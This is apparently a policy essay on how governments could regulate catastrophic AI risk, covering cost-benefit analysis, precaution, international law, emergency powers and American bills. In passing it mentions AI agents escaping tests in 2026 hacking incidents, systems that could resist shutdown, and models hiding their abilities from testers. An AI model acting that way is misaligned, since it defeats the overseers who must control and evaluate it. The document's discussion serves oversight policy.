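V = (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ (product of 1 + each cost)

Benefits and costs are both measured in well-being rather than money. Under a common assumption about how much a dollar matters to richer and poorer people, a 30 percent loss of income counts as 0.43 (1 ÷ 0.7 − 1) and a 20 percent loss as 0.25 (1 ÷ 0.8 − 1).

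| Catastrophes removed | V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.03 |

Each of the five projects passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone, but society should carry out only two of them. The costs compound while the benefits only add up, because each project takes a share of income from people whom the earlier projects have already made poorer. People would pay 30 percent of their income to remove one catastrophe but only about 46 percent to remove two.

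An agency that approves safety rules separately would miss this effect, which is larger when the policies cost more. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about a tenth of 1 percent of America's national income over the decade, so it would hardly change the case for anything else. Martin and Pindyck's result is more relevant to proposals that would cost several percent of national income, such as a long halt to AI development combined with very rapid cuts in emissions. A government should weigh the halt and the cuts against each other before it commits to either.

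### Choosing the least bad worst case

In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein considers what regulators should do when they can't assign probabilities. One option is to follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein generally defends cost-benefit analysis and doesn't recommend maximin for everyday regulation, but he thinks it can be reasonable when the worst outcome is catastrophic, its probability is unknown and avoiding it doesn't cost too much.

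Maximin belongs to a family of rules called the precautionary principle, under which, broadly, governments should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. Its advantage is that regulators can apply it without probabilities, using only a judgment about what could happen. If a $50 million shutdown system removes the one known way that an AI model could disable a country's hospitals, a regulator can require the system without waiting for forecasters to agree on the odds.

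The standard objection to maximin is that it applies however unlikely the disaster is. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious danger to millions of patients. If 3 million people would suffer, the expected number of victims is only 30, but maximin would still forbid the drug. Sunstein could answer that maximin doesn't apply because the example gives a probability. But then the regulator has to decide when a probability is too uncertain to use, and two officials with the same evidence may decide differently.

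A harder problem is that precautions can cause catastrophes too. Wiener gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, which could break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Research on dangerous viruses could cause a pandemic or provide the vaccine that stops one. Suppose the worst outcome of allowing such research is a leak that kills 10 million people, and the worst outcome of banning it is a natural pandemic that kills 11 million for lack of a vaccine. Maximin compares only these two worst-case guesses, so it would allow the research even if the leak were a thousand times as likely as the pandemic. If new evidence raised the estimated deaths from a leak to 12 million, maximin would require a ban.

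Phillips-Robins points out that the rule also gives little help with partial measures. No pandemic policy removes the possibility of the worst pandemic, so all of them have the same worst outcome, and agencies cannot use the rule to choose between buying masks and funding vaccines. Some defenders of precaution would take precautions only against threats above a minimum level of plausibility, but he replies that setting the minimum requires the probabilities they wanted to avoid. He concludes that agencies should start with cost-benefit analysis and add a full explanation in words.

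Phillips-Robins has the better general rule, but his argument leaves a narrower role for Sunstein's. When credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, more analysis may not settle the matter, and a regulator could reasonably pay for a cheap precaution that carries no catastrophic risk of its own. The shutdown system would probably qualify, but an indefinite ban on AI research probably would not, because it would be expensive and could make other catastrophes, including pandemics, harder to prevent.

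### Why agencies neglect rare disasters

The American government has done little of this analysis for any extreme risk. Phillips-Robins reported in 2022 that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of preventing a bioterrorist attack or controlling a hostile AI system. The difficulties with fat tails and discount rates can't explain this absence, since agencies publish analyses of many other uncertain things.

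In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can watch the fish disappear and learn to set limits. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes, which he calls "uncommons" risks, give no such gradual warning. People judge danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened. The prospect of damages or punishment also deters too little. The public often worries more than experts about ordinary hazards, but tends to worry less than experts about these catastrophes.

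Wiener concludes that the best reason for acting early is that we cannot learn from experience, rather than that we are uncertain. This distinction is useful because it excludes many risks that precautionary rules would cover. The side effects of a new painkiller may be very uncertain, but doctors will learn about them from the first patients and regulators can respond. Nobody could learn about a lethal engineered virus that way without unacceptable harm. AI falls between the two. Regulators have some experience of agents that escape from tests, from the hacking incidents of 2026, but none of a system that could defeat every attempt to shut it down.

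Lawyers share some of the blame. In his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner complains that the law was "making little contribution" to controlling these dangers. He thought lawyers should become as comfortable with science as antitrust lawyers are with economics. They would need to understand only enough science to work with scientists.

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, finds a more specific cause in how agencies' decisions are reviewed. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the cost-benefit analysis of each important rule that an agency proposes. OIRA can send back a rule whose costs exceed its benefits, but when an agency ignores a danger, OIRA has no proposal to review. It is also easier to block a rule in court than to force an agency to issue one. A company can challenge a new rule and often win, whereas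 people who want a rule have to show that the agency unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed action. Livermore says this is so hard to show that the right to sue has almost no practical effect.

This matters because agencies aren't always eager to regulate. Some economists, such as William Niskanen, thought officials would seek ever larger budgets and powers, but Livermore replies that a bigger budget doesn't raise an agency head's salary and that new rules bring lawsuits and hostile hearings in Congress. Officials have even less reason to act on a catastrophe that isn't clearly their responsibility. In 2022 no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. The bills that would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models would partly fill that gap.

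### Livermore's review and its precedents

Livermore proposes that the president order a government-wide Catastrophic Risk Review. OIRA would run it with a group of officials from different agencies and invite the public to suggest risks and remedies. The first round would cover the backlog of unassessed dangers, and later rounds would update the results. For each danger, officials would look for regulations, new laws, research funding and other measures whose benefits exceed their costs. They would then recommend action to the agencies or Congress.

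OIRA has occasionally pushed agencies to act. Under President George W. Bush, it sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" suggesting new rules or changes to old ones. In the most successful, it asked the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, agencies had to review their existing rules, and they identified several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that neither effort had overwhelming results and that both may have taken staff away from better projects. Both also dealt with problems that agencies already understood. Estimating the benefits of controlling an AI model would be much harder than estimating those of a food label, so these precedents are better evidence that OIRA can start such a review than that it can do it well.

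Phillips-Robins similarly proposes that every relevant agency send OIRA a yearly report with expert estimates of the catastrophic risks in its field and proposals for reducing them. Either plan would go further than the 2022 law that required the federal government to assess global catastrophic risks, because officials would have to compare the costs and benefits of particular measures. An agency that still did nothing would at least have to explain why. Both plans need funding, since OIRA is already short of staff, and a president who wants the results.

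### The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and its reversal

The government's instructions briefly became more favourable to preventing catastrophes. In April 2023 the Biden administration published a draft of the first new Circular A-4 in twenty years, with a default discount rate of 1.7 percent. Cordes, one of the draft's eight expert reviewers, thought this figure too precise and perhaps too low, because the central bank had held interest rates down during the years the government used to calculate it. He suggested about 3 percent, with higher and lower alternatives. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the final version, published that November, used 2 percent. The rate fell gradually for effects after 2079, reaching 1.1 percent for those in the late 2160s. The revision also made it easier for agencies to count benefits to people in other countries and encouraged them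 to work out how much a rule would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe to be worthwhile.

On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version. Agencies therefore returned to discount rates of 7 and 3 percent and to analyses that focus on Americans. Cordes thinks that the old circular still gives useful guidance but that the government missed a chance to improve it.

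The reversal has the least effect on the strongest arguments for prevention. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation uses a 7 percent discount rate and counts only American lives, so it works under the 2003 circular. That circular also lets agencies use break-even analysis when they can't put a number on a benefit. The reversal does more to weaken the case for measures that mostly protect people abroad or that address slow or distant dangers, because a 7 percent rate sharply reduces the value of preventing harm far in the future.

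Another part of the same order is a bigger obstacle. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings must offset the new regulation's cost. Suppose a rule on AI testing would cost companies $1 billion a year and prevent $30 billion a year in expected harm. The rule would easily pass a cost-benefit analysis, but the agency would still have to find $1 billion a year in savings from at least ten other rules, because the order limits costs regardless of benefits. The order exempts rules on national security and lets the budget director grant other exemptions, so officials could probably get a rule against AI-assisted weapons exempted. A rule against a less familiar danger would need an official willing to request an exemption.

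## Who should have the power to act on a risk that crosses borders and generations?

Cutting the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth $440 billion if we count only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people extinction would kill. At the same value per life, it is worth about $10.4 trillion if we count everyone alive. A $1 trillion precaution that achieved this reduction would therefore fail a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans, even though its benefit to the world would be about ten times its cost.

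People in other countries and people not yet born cannot vote out the officials who make this calculation. The strongest public AI models come from a few American companies that are subject mainly to American law, so the government with the most control over these companies represents only a small share of the people at risk.

### A state's duty to prevent harm abroad

International law gives countries some grounds for complaint when activity in another country harms them. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another state. It ordered Canada to pay compensation and required the smelter to control its emissions.

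The rule has since broadened. A state must take reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, to stop activities under its control from causing significant environmental harm in other states. This duty covers the activities of private companies. A state that took reasonable care has not broken the rule even if the harm happens.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles that treat a low probability of disastrous harm as seriously as a high probability of significant harm. The articles would require a state to authorise any activity that poses either risk before it starts, assess the possible harm, and notify and consult the countries it might affect. These rules would suit a dangerous AI training run well. But they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so governments could dispute whether they apply to software. No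 treaty has made them binding.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied the duty to a worldwide danger, climate change, in a unanimous advisory opinion. The judges said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard is strict because the threat is so serious. A government that fails to regulate companies' emissions may be breaking international law. Every state has a legal interest in the matter, so a country can object without having suffered damage itself. The judges treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules, which does not give people who are not yet born a right of their own.

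A country worried about American AI models could borrow much of this reasoning but would have trouble using it. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerned the environment. The judges could rely on climate reports that governments had already accepted, but governments have no comparable agreement on AI risk. Even a strong case might never be heard, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

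### When a satellite fell on Canada

States have occasionally agreed to pay for harm abroad without anyone having to prove carelessness. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is strictly liable for any damage the object does on the ground. This liability covers private launches from the state's territory, and the Convention sets no upper limit on compensation.

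In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada and the United States searched an area larger than many countries. Canada's costs were about C$14 million, and it claimed C$6 million of that. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Although the accident injured nobody and its cause was never in doubt, Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs, and the settlement took three years.

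The Convention has a more encouraging effect before a launch. Because the United States would have to pay for a private rocket's damage abroad, it has a financial reason to license launches carefully, and it requires launch companies to carry insurance. A similar treaty on AI would give governments a reason to check models before release. It would also need a rule for copied models. Investigators can usually trace a piece of a satellite to one launch, but a developer in one country may publish a model's weights, a company in a second may modify them, and a criminal in a third may use them.

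Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a less dramatic case in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but nobody knows how much the American developer owes them. The most extreme AI catastrophes would overwhelm the courts, regulators and compensation funds of any single country.

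Tran looks for models in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. Nuclear law spreads losses across private insurers, industry pools and governments. But Tran doubts that taxpayers should guarantee AI companies' losses in the same way, because AI development is mostly commercial and the companies would keep the profits. Charging developers in advance, as Trout suggests, would meet much of that objection. All of these schemes pay only after the harm has happened. Tran proposes no specific institution, because countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on one.

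### Human rights as a source of authority and a limit

In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), the legal scholar Silja Vöneky grounds the authority to act against these risks in human rights. Most governments have already accepted a duty to protect life, which can require them to restrain a dangerous private activity before anyone dies. Human rights also protect freedom of research, so a government needs good reasons for a ban and should restrict scientists no more than necessary. Human rights are a better foundation than counting lives alone, because they limit what a government may do as well as requiring it to act.

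Human rights treaties are weaker across borders because they mainly protect people within a state's territory or under its control. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted the right to life as also covering people abroad when an activity affects them in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way, but the United States has long rejected such broad readings.

Future people are harder still to represent, since courts have been reluctant to give them enforceable rights. In 2001 Israel's parliament instead created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills. Elected representatives can easily remove such an official because future people cannot vote. The commissioner's term ended in 2006, and parliament never appointed a successor.

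### The UN call and the Paris Call

Grant Wilson warned in 2013 that AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology did not fit existing treaties, which left each country more or less free to develop them without safeguards. He proposed a new international regime (summarised in Baum, 2020, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law*). Governments are still discussing whether to have one. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The call is not binding, and his term ends on December 31, so a successor will have to pursue it.

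Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

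The UN Security Council could do more. In 2004 it ordered every country to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and it could in principle issue a similar order about AI. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

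Any binding international rule therefore needs the consent of both the United States and China, which have begun with a smaller step. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not give either government the power to stop the other from causing one.

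An international reviewer might be more acceptable if it examined safety claims without deciding what companies could build. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, bases a similar proposal on the dispute over CERN's collider. Reviewers would ask questions much like Johnson's about whether a risk assessment was reliable, without estimating the probability of disaster or choosing between scientific theories. Arvidsson considers national courts, a new international agency and an existing organisation as possible reviewers. Such a body would threaten national control less than one that could ban a model, though a government would still have to act on its findings.

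### Two American proposals

For now, the power to stop a frontier model will come mainly from national law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people on most cognitive tasks or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

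The bill would also outlaw systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Both reckless and intentional violations would be crimes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

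Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the proposed ban would immediately pause work on advanced models, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before releasing a model.

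Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His outline of November 2026 would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei would also limit how fast AI improves, for example by requiring a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.

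The proposals differ most in what somebody has to prove.

| Measure | What the government could stop | What would justify stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban bill: permanent ban | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system | The system is superintelligent or has a precursor trait |
| Ban bill: pause | Developing an advanced model | The model's training used at least 10^25 operations |
| Ban bill: after the pause | Releasing an advanced model | The company has not obtained approval |
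| Amodei: blocking power | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | The model poses an "unacceptable risk" |
| Amodei: waiting period | Using a model to improve later ones | The model is significantly more capable |

If testers cannot tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, the department in the ban bill could withhold approval. Under Amodei's outline, the company could probably go ahead unless officials decided that the uncertainty was an unacceptable risk. It makes sense for the company to bear the burden of proof when a step is irreversible, such as publishing weights, but the government can reasonably bear more of it when officials can still switch the model off.

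The precursor list is the weakest part of the ban bill. The sponsors say that today's models can already automate research and hack computers, so Reason seems right that the bill would outlaw AI that companies are already developing. A law can ban possession of something, such as nuclear weapons, without proof that the owner will misuse it, but people need to know what is banned. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is too vague for that. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. That ban would be easier to define and perhaps easier to pass. The full bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although several employees of leading AI companies support it.

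"Unacceptable risk" is vague too, but the consequences are smaller, because a company would learn from an official decision that its model was unacceptable before anyone faced prison. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The outline gives the government more power than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated a month earlier, which required a judge's order.

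### Would the leading companies benefit?

Critics suspect that companies propose rules like these to protect their own position. Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November outline "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, counters in the headline that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

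That reply does not address which companies would thrive. Suppose testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while one with $200 million would spend 25 percent. A limit on how fast the whole industry improves could also prevent smaller companies from catching up.

Other parts of Amodei's outline would burden the leading company most. A waiting period for significantly stronger models applies first to whichever company has the strongest one, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. Legislators could reduce large companies' advantage by applying the expensive rules only to the most capable models and using public money for some of the tests. They should also keep developers from choosing their own testers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to keep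 liability lawsuits and to let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to offer either.

The suspicion is a good reason to keep companies from writing or enforcing the rules, but a weak argument against having rules, because without them the companies would regulate themselves.

### Emergency powers that never end

A more serious objection is that the usual limits on a government's emergency powers are hard to apply to the risk of extinction. These powers are usually supposed to be proportionate to the danger and to end when it does. A curfew during a riot is easy to judge by both standards. But the possible loss from extinction is so large that almost any measure can look proportionate, and the emergency has no obvious end. A year without a catastrophe might mean that the powers were working or that they were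 never necessary.

Some of the measures people have discussed are extreme. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a future in which small groups could easily destroy civilization. He imagines requiring everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, so that officials could intervene as soon as someone started building a weapon. He does not recommend this system and acknowledges that it could make tyranny worse, but the argument for it has the same form as the argument for much milder controls.

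Such powers could also cause a permanent loss. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He worried that people would accept a world government to prevent other catastrophes, which would make lasting tyranny more likely. A permanent worldwide dictatorship is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so giving extra weight to permanent losses strengthens the case against these powers as well as the case for them.

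Suppose an agency reduces the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 but adds a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of a permanent dictatorship, which would be half as bad as extinction. The added risk is as bad as a 1-in-4,000 yearly chance of extinction, so the agency does four times as much good as harm. If engineers later learn to control AI reliably, the agency might reduce the yearly chance of extinction by only 1 in 10,000. Keeping the agency unchanged would then do two and a half times as much harm as good.

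Governments often keep emergency powers too long. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, a German emergency decree suspended basic civil liberties, and it stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. In a much milder case, every American president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the national emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

However, even without a new law, officials in a crisis will look for older powers that were not designed for AI. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem when the government relies on legally doubtful powers and gives the affected company no due process, and it wants legislation to correct this. A narrow law passed in advance may be safer than whatever officials improvise.

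The objection is also weaker for some powers than for others. Inspecting a few companies' data centres and stopping a training run requires no surveillance of ordinary people. If training a dangerous model became so cheap that thousands of people could do it, enforcement would become much more intrusive. A government that wants to avoid such enforcement has a reason to control the publication of dangerous models' weights while only a few companies have them.

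### Four limits on a power to stop AI development

Judicial review is the most familiar safeguard. Getting a judge's approval beforehand could take too long when a model is about to escape, but a company might lose months if it could challenge an order only afterwards. Congress could let an order take effect immediately but lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. Federal courts already use a 14-day limit for emergency orders they issue without hearing the other side. The judge could check whether officials had followed the process and whether their evidence was reliable, using questions like Arvidsson's.

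Expiry dates are useful only if renewal is difficult. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 makes each emergency lapse after a year, but the president can renew it alone. The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled against such arrangements in 1983, so Congress now needs either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses. A power over AI would be safer if it ended unless Congress voted to extend it. The ban bill's pause would instead continue until the new department was fully staffed, so a president or Congress could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

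A law can also require more legislative support each time an emergency measure is extended. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that extending an emergency should first take a simple majority, then 60 percent of legislators, then 70 and finally 80. This would suit an order halting all frontier training, which should need broader support the longer it lasts. It would work badly for routine testing of new models, because once the threshold reached 80 percent, just over a fifth of legislators could end a safeguard that was still necessary.

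The government should also publish its evidence. Some test results would help people make weapons, so officials could publish a summary and show the rest to the judge and a congressional committee. Developers and independent scientists could then dispute the findings, and Congress would not have to rely only on the agency's claims when it voted on an extension.

None of these four limits gives foreigners a say, but the International Law Commission's articles suggest how a domestic law could. Before approving an irreversible step, the regulator would send other governments its risk assessment, with the dangerous details removed, and answer their objections in public. Those governments could not veto the step, but American officials would have to explain to the 96 percent of people at risk who live outside the United States why it was safe enough.

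## Does a separate law of catastrophe neglect people harmed one at a time?

A catastrophe law can overlook people who are already being harmed, as well as foreigners and future generations. Some researchers think laws about rare disasters draw attention away from people AI systems already harm, usually one at a time. They would rather strengthen ordinary law than create a separate category for catastrophes.

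### The case for dealing with present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known paper about the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They wanted legislators to focus on the "very real and very present" practices of AI companies, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power among a few people. They thought it was dangerous to be distracted by an imagined apocalypse, and they blamed the people who build and use AI systems rather than the systems themselves.

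In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini documented one such harm by testing commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

The critics argue partly that these harms are certain and partly that legislators have little time. Even a small chance of killing everyone can mean millions of expected deaths, so certainty doesn't settle the matter. But the critics can reply that Williams's arrest is documented, while nobody knows how small the chance of catastrophe is. Companies may also be more comfortable discussing future machines than the people harmed this year.

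The claim about time depends on what legislators would otherwise work on. People like Williams lose if a committee spends 30 hours on extinction that it would have spent on biased software, but not if it would have spent those hours on farm subsidies.

### When a threshold changes what a victim has to prove

Critics also object that a casualty threshold implies that deaths below it matter less. In the dispute over whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or one, the usual answer is that it only determines when a particular duty or power applies. But legislators can copy a number from one law into another where it serves a different purpose. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the thresholds in the company's draft bill as "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down,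 Anthropic Suggests* (2026). California law uses the number to help determine which risks a company must plan for, whereas the draft would have used it to determine when officials could stop a model. Cimino also accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

The objection is strongest when a threshold changes what individual victims can claim. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove that the AI model was defective. Its companion bill would put frontier models under ordinary product liability law, where proving a defect is usually the hardest part of the case. Suppose an AI system causes two factory explosions, and only the larger one counts as catastrophic. A worker burned in the smaller explosion would have a harder case than a worker with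 the same burns from the larger one.

Liability shields like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 create the opposite unfairness by leaving the victims of the larger accident with nothing. Either way, two people with the same injury have different rights because of how many others were hurt. A company's limited assets justify charging it in advance for the largest disasters, but not making one burned worker prove more than another.

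### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Those technologies changed the world over decades, as people and organisations slowly learned to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, leaving time to adapt existing laws.

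Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because the weapons exist and governments have come close to using them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system with goals of its own much more speculative, and they object to drastic policies that make sense only if such a catastrophe is likely.

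Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, so they would rely more on email filters and banks' checks to prevent fraud. Software companies can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own products before criminals exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting powerful models to a few licensed developers would make society more fragile. If most hospitals relied on the same three models, one fault could disable a third of those hospitals at once, as with the robots that share software.

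Some rules in the new AI laws are compatible with this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research into risks, all of which would help whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would find it much harder to support a licensing system like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

The hacking incidents of 2026 have weakened part of their case, because small losses of control are no longer speculative. Resilience also works only if enough people survive to recover. Vaccines and backup power stations would help after many global catastrophes, but not after extinction. Their approach is a good basis for most AI law, but not for deciding whether to allow a step that might kill everyone.

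### Do warnings about extinction reduce other worries?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as biased decisions, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

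The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In any case, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

A single experiment could have missed a small distraction effect. The experiments had 3,600 participants on average. With three or four equal groups, that would usually be enough to detect a change of about an eighth of a standard deviation, or about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An effect large enough to transform public opinion would very probably have shown up.

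These experiments are good evidence about worry, but they don't test how legislatures divide limited time. Participants could give every risk the highest score, whereas a committee that spends an afternoon on a hearing for one bill cannot spend it on another. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of news coverage and lobbying. A closer test would give people a fixed budget to divide among the risks. The best test would compare what legislatures did about everyday harms before and after they took up catastrophic ones.

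### What legislators have done

On October 7, 2026, two Democrats in Congress published proposals on AI harms. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, one would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, and the other dealt with "catastrophic" risks.

The first was Representative Lori Trahan's discussion draft of the CLAIM (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

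The second was a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Federal experts would write safety standards covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and an independent auditor would have to confirm that a model met them before its release. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles, one of which covers children, workers and human oversight of important decisions. The framework has no legislative text yet, and an aide said it could become more than one bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

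The coincidence shows that Congress can consider both subjects at once. Trahan had already helped write the Great American AI Act, which is mainly about catastrophic risk. But writing a draft takes little time compared with hearings, negotiations and votes. Critics could also point out that Cantwell's framework covers children, workers and everyone subject to automated decisions in a single principle.

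Congress has many proposals about everyday harms. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists bills on deceptive advertising and on using AI to impersonate people. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, they began preparing legislation on testing, consumer protection and liability together, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

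Enacted laws are better evidence. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. None of the federal bills on frontier models had become law by December 2026. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and two weeks later Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and lets injured users sue. He vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the same day because he thought it might amount to a ban, not because legislators had spent the session on catastrophic risks.

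The critics have somewhat stronger evidence in Europe. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months. People wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would have to wait longer for protection. But the Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards were not ready, so the delay is weak evidence that catastrophic risks distracted regulators from individual harms.

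There is little evidence that catastrophe laws have displaced laws about everyday harms. Catastrophe laws may still influence which harms legislators think of as AI policy issues, and the definitions in those laws can leave out a large amount of suffering.

### Ten thousand injuries and no catastrophe

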